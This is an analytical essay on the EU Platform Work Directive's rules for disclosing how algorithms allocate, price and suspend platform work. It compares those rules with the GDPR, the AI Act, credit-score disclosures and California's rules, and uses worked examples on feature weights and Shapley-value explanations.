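# The EU Platform Work Directive as a precedent for disclosing how AI systems decide about people

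## The Platform Work Directive and the kinds of disclosure

The Platform Work Directive is a European Union law about people who get paid work through apps such as Uber, Glovo and Bolt. The EU adopted it in October 2024 as *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The Directive makes it easier for these people to show that they are really employees. It also regulates algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, monitor, rate or end people's work. Platforms must tell people what the software takes into account, give reasons for individual decisions and leave the most serious decisions to a human. Banks and ordinary employers use software for similar decisions about loans and job applications, so the Directive may serve as a model outside the gig economy.

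### Algorithmic management in one courier's day

A courier who delivers meals by bicycle might open her app at noon and wait for a job. A dispatch program scores the couriers near a restaurant, perhaps by distance and by how often each has accepted past offers, and offers the job to the one with the highest score. If she is chosen, her screen shows a pick-up point, a destination and a price, and she has half a minute to accept. Another program has set the price, which may be higher on a wet evening than on a dry afternoon. If she declines, the refusal may go into her record.

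After the delivery, the customer gives a number of stars and the app logs how long the courier took. Both figures go into her rating, which may determine how early she can book next week's shifts. Then two customers report missing food on the same evening, a fraud-detection program flags the pattern, and the next morning she cannot log in. She knows the result of each decision but can only guess what went into it.

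The Directive's preamble describes the same situation. Algorithms increasingly do what managers used to do (allocating tasks, setting pay for a job, evaluating work, punishing workers), and the people affected often cannot find out how the algorithms work or how their own behaviour changes the outcome. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders by cutting their access to shifts when they had missed work, even through sickness or a strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The same article cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those later cleared their names. An advocacy group collected these figures from workers' own accounts, but even a much lower rate of mistaken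 deactivations would matter to people who lose their income as soon as an account closes.

### What the Directive covers

The European Commission proposed the law in December 2021, after trade unions and employers' organisations failed to agree to negotiate their own rules. Most of the dispute was about employment status. The proposal listed five signs that a platform controls its workers, and any two would have triggered a presumption of employment. In February 2024, France, Germany, Greece and Estonia blocked a text that negotiators for the Parliament and the member states had already agreed. It was the second time a blocking minority had stopped the law (De La Feld, 2024). The Parliament approved the text that April and completed a corrected version in September (Council of the EU, 2024). The member states' governments adopted it on 14 October 2024, with only Germany abstaining, according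 to *Zero for 27* (2026), on the blog Thoughts of a European. The final version has no list of signs and leaves the test of control largely to each country's law.

The Directive applies to "digital labour platforms", which are businesses that meet four conditions. They provide a service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, they do so at a customer's request, the service necessarily involves organising paid work by individuals, and they use automated systems to monitor those individuals or make decisions about them. A taxi firm whose dispatcher assigns rides by radio fails the last condition. The Directive also excludes holiday-rental sites, marketplaces for second-hand goods and websites that merely list tradespeople. The company can be based anywhere, provided the person works in the EU, and the work may be entirely online, such as tagging images. Simet and Bacciarelli put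 the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million.

The directive defines a "person performing platform work" as anyone who works through a platform, whether employed or self-employed. A "platform worker" is someone in that group who has an employment relationship or whom the law deems to have one. The chapter on employment status brings more people into this narrower category by presuming employment where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work. A platform that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Most of the rules in the chapter on algorithmic management also protect the self-employed, though some apply only to employees or operate through their representatives.

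The reason is that the EU can legislate on working conditions under one article of its founding treaties and on personal data under another. The directive's preamble cites both articles and states that neither aim "is secondary to the other". Labour law covers employees, but data-protection law also covers freelance couriers, because it applies to anyone whose data a company processes.

The two chapters also affect each other in practice. Under Article 4, the use of automated systems to organise the work is one of the facts that bear on employment status. A courier who learns from the platform that refusing jobs lowers her priority can therefore use this in court to argue that the platform controls her. This gives platforms a motive, which a bank explaining a credit score does not have, to describe their systems blandly.

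The whole chapter depends on its definition of an "automated decision-making system", which covers systems that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting people who do platform work. Article 2 lists recruitment, access to assignments, earnings (including the price of a single job), working time, safety, training, promotion and the suspension or closing of an account. Because the definition includes systems that only support decisions, a platform cannot escape its duties by placing a person at the end of the process. If the fraud program recommends closing the courier's account and a member of staff clicks to confirm, the program is still covered. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, so a formula that an engineer typed into a spreadsheet counts as much as a neural network if it shapes who gets the work.

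### Five kinds of disclosure

"Algorithmic transparency" can mean several kinds of disclosure. The least informative is notice that a system is in use, as when a courier learns that software allots the jobs. With general-rule disclosure, she learns in advance which factors the software uses and how much each counts, for example that distance to the restaurant matters most and her acceptance rate about half as much. An individual explanation gives the reasons for one decision about one person after it is made, for example that two customers reported missing food on Tuesday evening.

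Test or audit results show how a system behaves across many people. They might show that it suspends riders with foreign names more often than others with the same number of complaints. The last kind of disclosure is the code itself or, if the system learned its rule from data, the trained model.

None of these kinds of disclosure can replace the others. Our courier could know the general rule perfectly and still not know that the platform has attached another rider's complaints to her account. An individual explanation would show her this, but it could not tell her whether the program treats foreign riders worse, because that takes figures on many riders. The code would mean little to her without an expert and, usually, the data it processes.

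| Kind of disclosure | Does the Directive require it? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes (Article 9) | People doing the work, applicants and workers' representatives; authorities on request |
| General rule | Yes, as "main parameters" and their relative importance (Article 9) | The same |
| Reasons for one decision | Yes (Article 11) | The person concerned |
| Results of tests or audits | In part (Articles 8 and 10) | Workers' representatives; for one of the two documents, also individuals and authorities on request |
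| Code or model | No general duty, but a court can order it as evidence (Article 21) | The court, which must be able to protect confidential material |

The Directive requires platforms to share two documents that contain something like test results. One is the data-protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks that processing personal data poses to people. The other is an evaluation, at least every two years, of how individual automated decisions have affected the people who do the work, including whether they receive equal treatment. The platform carries out both itself, although it must seek the views of the people concerned for the assessment and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. The Directive does not require an outside auditor or publication, so a journalist or a rival platform's riders would have no right to see either document.

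Article 21 applies only once there is a dispute. It requires that national courts have the power to order a platform to produce relevant evidence, including confidential information. This could include source code if a judge thought it necessary.

### The GDPR and the AI Act

Two other EU laws deal with automated decisions. Both are regulations, which apply directly in every member state, whereas a directive takes effect through national legislation.

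The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers personal data in every sector. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The word "solely" has weakened Article 22, since a company could argue that an employee's signature took a decision outside its scope. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing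 a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The Platform Work Directive settles most of that argument for platforms, because it covers systems used to "take or support" decisions.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices and places extra duties on high-risk systems, including those that companies use to recruit staff, allocate tasks based on personal behaviour or traits, and assess people's creditworthiness. Most of these duties fall on the vendor (the Act says "provider"), which must test the system, document it and supply instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it to decide about people. The deployer must arrange human oversight and tell the people concerned that it is using such a system. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain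 individual decisions. The high-risk requirements were due to apply to recruitment and credit scoring in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Most of the information that the AI Act requires thus goes from vendor to deployer or to the authorities, and little reaches the applicant or the borrower. The Act also differs from the Directive in scope. It defines AI by a system's capacity to infer how to produce its outputs, so a dispatch formula that engineers wrote entirely by hand would probably fall outside it.

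### Transposition as of December 2026

All but four member states missed the Directive's deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, published by the news site EUobserver. Haász (2026), relaying that count, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the Directive into effect. Two days earlier, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three, leaving out Lithuania, whose parliament voted on the day their article appeared.

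Lithuania's is also the best documented of the four. Its parliament passed the changes to the Labour Code on 1 December by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to the parliamentary press release carried by ELTA, *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. Lithuania may still have missed the deadline, because the Directive required national rules to be in force by 2 December and the headline of 15min's *Nuo sausio* ("From January") suggests that the changes take effect in the new year.

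In Slovakia, the president had signed the law by mid-October (Teraz.sk, *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon*, 2026). Estonia, one of the four countries that had blocked the Directive in 2024, has passed a deliberately lean version. The economy minister, Erkki Keldo, called it a minimal transposition when the government approved the bill in August (Tähismaa, *Valitsus*, 2026). The law still requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers (Деловые ведомости, *Работа через приложения по-новому*, 2026).

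Italy's position is less certain. A decree-law of April 2026 overlapped with the Directive but did not transpose it in full, according to Eurofound's *Italian Decree-Law No. 62 of 30 April 2026 on Fair Wages* (2026). On 31 July the government sent parliament a draft decree for full transposition, which the Camera dei Deputati published as *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026). The draft was due to take effect on 2 December, according to DLA Piper's *Italy publishes draft legislation implementing the EU Platform Work Directive*. Both press counts include Italy among the member states that finished in time.

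The two largest member states, Germany and France, are among the late ones. Germany had published no draft by 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli report, even though the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had called for a bill before the deadline (Bronowicka and Kocher, *Employees without Employers*, 2026). France was still drafting, and its labour minister had said that the country would be late. On 2 December the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, Roxana Mînzatu, urged governments to transpose the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The Commission can take late states to court, but until Germany has a law, a courier in Berlin generally cannot enforce Article 9 or Article 11 against a private company, because a directive binds governments.

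### The Directive as a precedent

Evidence on how disclosure works in practice must therefore come mostly from older laws. For now, the Directive's value as a precedent lies in its drafting. The EU had algorithmic-transparency duties before the Directive, although the European Commission credits it with the first ones in *Future of Work in Europe*. The GDPR already required disclosure of the "logic involved", and since 2020 a regulation has required online marketplaces to tell the businesses that sell there which "main parameters" determine their ranking. This history supports borrowing from the Directive, because its central phrase, "main parameters", was used in commercial law before labour law and is not specific to employment.

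The Directive is also much more exact than related EU laws. It specifies what a platform must disclose, to whom and by when, whereas the GDPR leaves courts to work out what "meaningful" means. It also covers software that only assists a human decision-maker, and many employers and lenders would describe their own software that way. Its deadline fell exactly a year before the AI Act's postponed duties on recruitment and credit scoring, so regulators have a little time to copy what works.

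These duties may suit only work. The preamble calls platforms "a distinct form" of organising services. A courier deals with the same system dozens of times a day for months, so she can use a published rule and notice when the platform departs from it. She may also have a union to read the technical documents for her. Someone who applies once for a mortgage has neither advantage, and the lender may worry more than a platform would that applicants will manipulate their figures to fit a published rule.

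I would not settle this for the Directive as a whole, because its duties lean on the working relationship to very different degrees.

Article 9(5) requires a platform to tell job applicants the general rule its selection software follows before the procedure starts, even though they have no contract with the platform yet and no representative. Article 11, which covers reasons for decisions, does not extend to applicants in this way. An applicant whom the software screens out therefore seems to have a right to know the rule, but no right to an explanation of how it was applied to her.

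## Publishing the general rule before decisions are made

Article 9 contains nearly all of the Directive's rules on disclosing the general rule, including the notice to applicants. It lists what a platform must state, then sets out who is entitled to how much of that information and when. Most of the list is precise, but the central duty, to state the "relative importance" of the main parameters, is a weak point. A platform can work out relative importance in more than one honest way, and these methods can rank the same factors differently.

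### What a platform has to state

The article covers automated monitoring systems, which record or evaluate the work, and automated decision-making systems. For monitoring systems, the platform must state which data and actions it monitors (customers' ratings included), why and how it monitors them, and who receives the data, including other companies in its group. For decision-making systems, it must disclose that it uses or is introducing one, and which categories of decision the system takes or supports. It must also state the rule itself: the categories of data, the main parameters and their relative importance, and how a person's own data or behaviour influences the decisions.

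Parameters are different from the data used to calculate them. The dispatch program may use location data from the courier's phone to calculate her distance to the restaurant, but it could also use the same data to count how often she stops on the way. If a notice named only the data, she wouldn't know how the program used it. The item on behaviour is the most practical one for her. It should state that declining a job lowers her acceptance rate, and perhaps also whether an offer that times out counts as declined and how many past offers the rate covers.

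The platform must also state its grounds for restricting, suspending or closing an account, refusing payment, changing someone's contractual status, or making any comparably harmful decision. The European Union did not define "grounds", and platforms will probably read the word loosely. "Repeated reports of missing food" is a ground, but the threshold that flagged our courier's account, two reports in one evening, may be only a detail of how the platform detects the problem. A platform would want to keep the threshold secret, since a thief who knew it could stop after one report. However, the fraud program is also a decision-making system, so if the number of reports is one of its main parameters, the notice has to mention that parameter even if the threshold stays secret.

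The last item on the list requires the platform to name every category of decision that its automated systems take or support and that affects people "in any manner", however trivial. The platform does not have to state any parameters for these minor decisions.

Article 9 does not require a platform to disclose what type of model it uses or what data it trained the model on. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* sets out a register of workplace algorithms that would include both, along with the relative importance of the inputs. The model type and training data would be a good place for a union's technical expert to start, though they matter less to a courier than the information she does get.

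### Who receives the notice, and when

| Reader | Version | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Concise, and only about systems used in the selection | Before the selection starts |
| Person doing the work | Concise, about systems that directly affect them; a detailed version on request | By the first working day, before relevant changes, and on request |
| Workers' representatives | Detailed, about all relevant systems | Before the platform uses a system, before relevant changes, and on request |
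| National authorities | Detailed, about all relevant systems | On request |

Every version must be in writing, on paper or on screen, and in plain language. According to the preamble, the versions differ in detail because their readers have different needs. Individuals should be "effectively informed", while representatives and authorities need enough detail to do their jobs. This seems sensible, because a courier with half a minute to accept a job will not read a technical document, but a union can pay someone to read it and complain before the system goes live.

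Article 9 requires a platform to give notice before it introduces changes that affect working conditions, the organisation of work or the monitoring of performance, but it sets no minimum notice period. A platform could apparently comply by announcing a new formula on Thursday night and applying it on Friday morning.

Applicants receive only the concise notice. They can't request the detailed one, because that right belongs to people who already do platform work. The concise notice must still cover the same items, including the main parameters and their relative importance. If a courier app selects people through an identity check and a waiting list ordered by software, a few sentences would be enough. The easiest way to inform applicants before selection starts is to put the notice on the sign-up page. Journalists and rival platforms can read it there too, so the notice for applicants could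 be the only one the public sees.

Article 9 also lets people doing the work check the rule against their own records. They can obtain the personal data their work has generated in the platform's systems, including ratings and reviews, free of charge and in a machine-readable format, and can have the platform send it directly to a third party. The preamble gives another platform as an example of a third party, but the article does not seem to exclude a union that wants to pool the records of several hundred couriers. With enough records, the union could see whether couriers who refuse more jobs get fewer offers, and by how much. Applicants could not check a rule this way because they have no such records to pool.

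### One dispatch score and two honest notices

Suppose that the courier's platform calculates a score for every available courier and offers the job to the one with the highest:

score = 0.5 × acceptance rate + 0.3 × customer rating + 0.2 × proximity

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Couriers differ a good deal in the share of jobs they accept and in how far they are from the restaurant, but their ratings are nearly identical because most customers give five stars out of habit. The standard deviation, which measures how far couriers typically are from the average, is 0.20 for acceptance rate, 0.25 for proximity and 0.02 for rating. If the platform converted ratings from a scale of one to five stars, 0.02 is less than a tenth of a star. Multiplying each factor's weight by its standard deviation shows how far that factor typically moves couriers' scores apart.

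| Factor | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Share of the summed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 64% |
| Customer rating | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 4% |
| Proximity | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 32% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.156 | 100% |

Customer rating has 30% of the weight but about 4% of the spread. A platform that takes "relative importance" to mean weight would write:

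> We offer each job to the available courier with the highest score. Your acceptance rate makes up 50% of the score, your customer rating 30% and your distance from the restaurant 20%.

If it takes the phrase to mean spread, it would write:

> We offer each job to the available courier with the highest score. Most of the difference between couriers' scores comes from acceptance rate (about 64%) and distance from the restaurant (about 32%). Customer ratings are so similar that they account for only about 4%.

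Both notices are true. Article 9 does not explicitly require percentages, but the notices would still differ without them, because the first ranks customer rating second and the other ranks it last.

A courier who reads the first notice may put a lot of effort into pleasing customers. But a typical rise of 0.02 in her rating adds only 0.006 to her score, which she could also gain by accepting about one more offer in every eighty. She would have known from the second notice that the effort would gain her little. However, the second notice would mislead a courier whose account has complaints about another rider attached to it. If her rating falls from 0.95 to 0.55, her score falls by 0.12, which is more than the effect of a typical difference in acceptance rate. She needs the weight to work out how a change in her own figures would affect her score, because the spread only describes what currently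 separates couriers.

Neither figure is stable, because the spread depends on who is working. It can change between a quiet Tuesday and a wet Saturday, and the platform would not have to send a new notice because it has not changed the software. The platform can also choose how to measure spread. If the three factors vary independently and it compares variances (the squares of the figures in the fourth column), acceptance rate accounts for 80%, proximity for 20% and rating for 0.3%.

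Weights have a different problem, which is that they depend on the units. Suppose every courier's rating lies between 0.9 and 1, and engineers rescale the ratings so that 0.9 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. They must then cut the weight on rating from 0.3 to 0.03 to keep every dispatch decision the same. Rating now has about 4% of the total weight instead of 30%. A platform could make almost any factor look large or small by rescaling it in this way.

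A platform may prefer to publish 50% for acceptance rate rather than 64% or 80%, because penalties for refusing jobs are relevant to employment status. Article 9 does not clearly rule out any of these figures. It refers to importance "in the automated decision-making", which suggests effects on actual decisions and so favours the spread. But the courier also has a right to know how her behaviour influences the decisions, and for that she needs the weight.

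A notice that gave the weights, the scale and the usual range of each factor would show how much each factor affects the score. This would take one more line, such as "most couriers' ratings are between 0.94 and 0.98". National authorities could ask for this in the detailed version without any change to the Directive. This approach works because the score is a simple sum. A model that has learned its rule from data has no such weights to publish, and the measures of importance that engineers use instead can give conflicting results.

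### "Main parameters" in commercial law

The wording comes from the 2019 law on online marketplaces, the Platform-to-Business Regulation. Its Article 5 requires marketplaces to state the main parameters of their ranking and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance, and requires search engines to publish the main parameters and their relative importance. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms more generally, applies similar wording to recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or products to show a user. Platforms must state the criteria that matter most and the reasons for their relative importance.

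The EU requires more disclosure from a platform that ranks couriers than from one that ranks hotels. Under the 2019 regulation, a marketplace could explain that it favours fast delivery because customers value it, without revealing how much delivery speed counts. Article 9 follows the regulation's stricter clause for search engines and requires platforms to disclose the relative importance of each main factor. It also lacks the regulation's exception allowing marketplaces and search engines to withhold information that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive consumers by manipulating the results.

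Regulators have enforced Article 5. On 6 November 2025 the Italian communications authority, AGCOM, found that Refurbed, a fairly small marketplace for reconditioned electronics, had published its main ranking parameters late. The French authorities had found a similar breach by Booking, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth*. The Refurbed case is of little help with the dispatch score, because a regulator can establish that publication was late without deciding what relative importance means.

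There may be no further cases, because the European Commission has proposed repealing the whole regulation. The proposal is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the package of the same name that postponed the AI Act's duties. The Commission argues that the Digital Services Act has made large parts of the regulation redundant, according to ProMarket's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026). Opponents objected in a joint statement, available from the Dutch government publisher Officiële bekendmakingen. Some signatories had received a notable number of requests about ranking, and they warned that repealing Article 5 would take enforcement away from national regulators.

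The member states seem to have listened. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May 2026, appears to replace the full repeal with a list of articles to delete, and Article 5 is not on the list. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. If that position kept the May wording, they will defend Article 5 in negotiations with the Parliament. Repeal would not change a platform's duties under the Directive, but it would remove the closest source of practice on how to describe a ranking.

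Veale, Silberman and Binns (2023), in *Fortifying the algorithmic management provisions in the proposed Platform Work Directive*, judged the Commission's draft "well-drafted" overall, but expected platforms to resist it in the legislature and again during implementation and enforcement. They therefore looked for passages that could be misinterpreted, and called for more transparency both before and after decisions. The clause on main parameters changed little in the negotiations. The final text added the categories of data and requires notice before a change, whereas the draft required it "in the event of substantial changes".

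Rosin and Parviainen (2025), in *Improving the transparency of algorithmic management in platform work*, compared the final Platform Work Directive with the GDPR, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, the AI Act and the Transparent and Predictable Working Conditions Directive, a 2019 law on what employers must tell their staff. They conclude that it clearly improves on all four. It protects people whatever their employment status, covers monitoring as well as decisions, and imposes broader and more clearly defined duties. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, sum up the required level of detail as "parameters and logic, not formulas", and wrote the notices for their simulation of ride-hailing drivers to that level of detail.

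The comparison is fair, but a disclosure duty can be clearer than similar duties and still allow two notices that give a courier opposite advice. This can happen because the duty doesn't require the platform to publish its formula. If the platform had to publish the three weights and the scales, nobody would need to argue about what "importance" means, although rivals could then copy the rule.

### What drivers want to know

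Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Rideshare Transparency*, asked what information drivers lack. They interviewed nine Uber and Lyft drivers in the north-eastern United States, who marked up screenshots of the apps. They then used a language model to search more than a million Reddit posts and comments by drivers for similar complaints. Drivers who post on Reddit are probably angrier than average, so the counts are better evidence of what bothers drivers than of how many are bothered.

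The main complaints fell under four subjects: promotions (bonuses and surge pricing), with 11,490; fares, with 9,083; how the app allocates rides, with 7,221; and routes, with 3,546. About two thirds of these complaints concerned pay. The most common complaint, with 7,202 mentions, was that drivers did not understand how the platform calculated fares.

The interviews show how drivers can be harmed when they have to guess at a rule. One driver worried about his acceptance rate, so he set the app to accept every ride, including some that paid very little for the distance. A woman who felt unsafe in certain neighbourhoods late at night would not cancel trips there, for fear of damaging her record. Both believed that these figures affected the work they were offered, but neither could be sure. Drivers asked for this effect to be explained, preferably after the ride, since they typically have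 under ten seconds to accept an offer. A notice under Article 9 would give them that explanation if the platform interpreted "relative importance" in a way that reflected the consequences of refusing a ride.

Article 9 would help less with pay. One driver had screenshots of Uber's rates on either side of the Garden State Parkway in New Jersey. Pick-ups to the east paid $1.23 a mile and $0.21 a minute, while those to the west paid $0.70 and $0.18, though the two could be less than a mile apart. The Directive covers the pricing of individual jobs, so a European platform with a similar system would have to disclose that pick-up location affects pay, if location is a main parameter. It could probably do so without publishing the two rates, which the driver would want to know.

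Much of what drivers asked for was specific information rather than general rules, such as the full destination before accepting a trip, a map showing where a surge zone ends, and a breakdown of what the passenger paid. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues propose that platforms publish regular transparency reports with 51 indicators. Of these, 24 describe rides, 11 describe drivers' earnings, ratings and similar details, and seven cover the platform's policies. Only nine concern the algorithms, including their inputs, outputs and incentives. Article 9 would supply some of those nine and few of the others, so drivers may find its notices disappointing even where platforms write them well.

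### Credit scores that reveal more of the formula

Credit bureaus have already faced the problem of explaining a score to millions of people, and SCHUFA, the largest in Germany, now publishes far more than Article 9 would require. The new score it introduced in 2026 uses twelve criteria, including the age of a person's oldest credit card, time at the current address, recent requests for credit and missed payments. Consumers receive points for each criterion, and the total ranges from 100 to 999. They can look up their points for each criterion and add them up themselves.

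A points system avoids the ambiguity in the dispatch example. Points combine a criterion's weight with its scale, so changing the units would not change the points a person sees. If she loses 100 points for a missed payment and 10 for a recent move, she can compare the two without a definition of relative importance. She also learns her own result, which Article 9 leaves to the separate right to an explanation.

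FICO, the American company behind the score that most US lenders use, publishes much less. It gives percentages for five categories: payment history (35%), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and mix of credit types (10%). FICO describes these figures as the importance of each category for the general population and warns that they can differ from person to person, so nobody could use them as weights in a formula. They seem closer to the spread than to the weight, although FICO does not publish the calculation. A borrower learns from them that paying on time matters most, but she cannot tell whether closing an old card would lower her score by five points or fifty.

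Both companies publish this for anyone to read, including people who have not yet applied for a loan. But neither bureau can explain a lender's whole decision, because the credit score is only part of it. A bank may also look at income, rent and its own records of the customer, and it sets the score below which it refuses. Someone with 850 SCHUFA points can therefore check every one of them and still not know why the bank refused her. Article 9 gives outsiders no access to such information, but if it applied to banks, the bank would have to state how much the bureau's score counts beside these other factors and on what grounds it turns people down. It would also have to announce changes in advance.

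A points table is easiest to publish when the score is a simple sum. SCHUFA chose a simple design, and a platform could do the same for dispatch. It may not want to, because couriers could respond to a published table within the hour, whereas borrowers can't change how long they have held a credit card.

### California's notice before automated decisions

California comes closest to applying a duty like Article 9 across sectors. The state's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the notice requirements. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, health care and employment, including work as an independent contractor. An app that assigns rides to self-employed drivers can therefore fall under the same rule as a company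 that screens job applications.

The business must give people a "pre-use notice" no later than when it collects the personal data that the system will process. The notice must explain why the business uses the technology and how the technology processes personal data to reach a decision, including the categories of data that affect the output. It must also describe the type of output, such as a score or a ranking, and how the business uses it. Finally, it must tell people that they have the right to opt out and to ask for more information, and what process the business would use for those who opt out. Article 9 does not require this last item, because the Directive gives couriers no right to have a person instead of the algorithm assign their jobs. The right to opt out has exceptions, one of which covers many hiring tools.

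California does not require businesses to say which factors count more. An earlier draft would have made them disclose the system's logic, including the "key parameters" that affect its output, which is almost the Directive's wording. The final notice rule requires them to disclose only the categories of data. An applicant for a warehouse job in Fresno may learn that software scores her work history and her questionnaire answers, while an applicant to a courier platform in Tallinn should also learn which of the two counts more. New York City's older hiring law similarly requires employers to list the traits that a tool assesses, but not to rank them.

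The Californian rules also apply to fewer systems, covering only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter understands the software's ranking, weighs it against other information and has the authority to depart from it, the employer owes no notice. Under Article 9, the recruiter's involvement would not remove the duty to give notice, because the Directive includes systems that merely support a decision. The gap is wider in lending, because California's privacy statute exempts personal data that banks handle under federal financial-privacy law. Many loan applicants will therefore get no notice, even though the rules name lending as a significant decision.

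## Stating the rule of a learned model

Engineers wrote the dispatch formula by hand, so the platform could publish it. In many other systems that decide about people, a program derives the rule from past cases, such as loans that borrowers did or didn't repay, and the company keeps the version that predicts best. The result is still a rule, because it determines how inputs lead to outputs. But a courier or a job applicant can only use a rule that someone can state briefly. For many learned models, the best anyone can offer is a summary, and different honest summaries of the same model can conflict.

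### A points table, hundreds of trees and a language model

A program can learn a simple points table from data, much like the one SCHUFA publishes. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, tested such a program on twelve data sets. Its tables predicted competitively and, when the task was to sort cases into classes, needed 60% fewer rules on average than tables built by regression. Such a table is itself the model's rule, and anyone can apply it by adding up the points by hand.

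A boosted tree model is much harder to state. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the cancellation rate above 10%?) that ends in a number. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers. If the model has hundreds of inputs, the cancellation rate may appear in fifty trees, with a different threshold and alongside different factors in each. A printout of every branch would state the model exactly, but a courier could not find the rule in it. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) points out that such models leave a lender with no table of coefficients to give a regulator.

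A language model that reads CVs has no fixed list of inputs. It processes the text itself, so anything in the text can affect the score, including tone and layout. Engineers call the billions of numbers inside the model its "parameters", but the Directive uses the word differently, and an applicant would learn nothing from those numbers.

### Dividing the credit for a suspension

A common way to summarise a complicated model is to give each factor a share of the credit for the output. The best-known method is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, set out the formula for credit models. For factor i out of n factors, it is:

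φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other factors, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of factors in the group. In the version used here, v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the courier's values and all the rest have those of a reference courier. The second bracket is the change in output when factor i switches to her value after the factors in S have switched. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before i.

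Suppose the platform suspends a courier only if she cancels more than 10% of her jobs and her rating is below 4.6 stars. Our courier cancels 14% and has 4.4 stars. The reference courier cancels 5% and has 4.8 stars, so she meets neither condition.

| Cancellations | Rating | Output (1 = suspended) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (reference) | 4.8 (reference) | 0 |
| 14% (hers) | 4.8 (reference) | 0 |
| 5% (reference) | 4.4 (hers) | 0 |
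| 14% (hers) | 4.4 (hers) | 1 |

Two factors can switch in only two orders, and each order has a weight of ½. If cancellations switch first, they change nothing, because the reference rating is still good enough, but if they switch second, they trigger the suspension. The Shapley value for cancellations is therefore ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½, and the same calculation gives ½ for rating.

These figures are correct, but the courier could easily misread them. Either cutting her cancellations to 10% or raising her rating to 4.6 would be enough to lift the suspension. But because cancellations get half the credit, she may think that fixing them would get her only halfway to reinstatement.

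If the platform instead suspended anyone who failed either test, she would get the same figures but would have to fix both factors to avoid suspension. The first factor to switch would trigger the suspension and the second would add nothing, so each would again average one half.

The figures also depend on the reference courier. Under the original rule, a courier who cancels 14% of jobs but has 4.8 stars keeps his account. If the platform uses him as the reference, rating gets all the credit and cancellations get none, although neither the rule nor her record has changed. The zero doesn't mean that cancellations are irrelevant. *Null importance* (2026) argues more generally that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on how the analyst defines v.

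Splitting credit can also push a factor out of an explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from lending. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Short history and heavy use each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. If the entry for credit use were wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

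A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem by describing a change that would have reversed the decision. The platform could write, "If you had cancelled no more than 10% of your jobs, we would not have suspended you." The courier now knows what to do. But she doesn't learn that her rating mattered too, so if the platform had attached another rider's complaints to her account, she might never find out. She would need a second counterfactual to learn about the rating, and a model with hundreds of inputs may have thousands of counterfactuals.

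Counterfactuals can also be true but useless as advice. In a credit data set of 1,000 cases, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) reports a rejected applicant whom the model would have accepted had they asked for 38 more in credit. A lender could hardly tell the applicant to do that, but anyone checking the model would want to know about it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends counterfactuals for the affected person and Shapley values for auditors and people deciding disputes. This division fits the courier's case fairly well.

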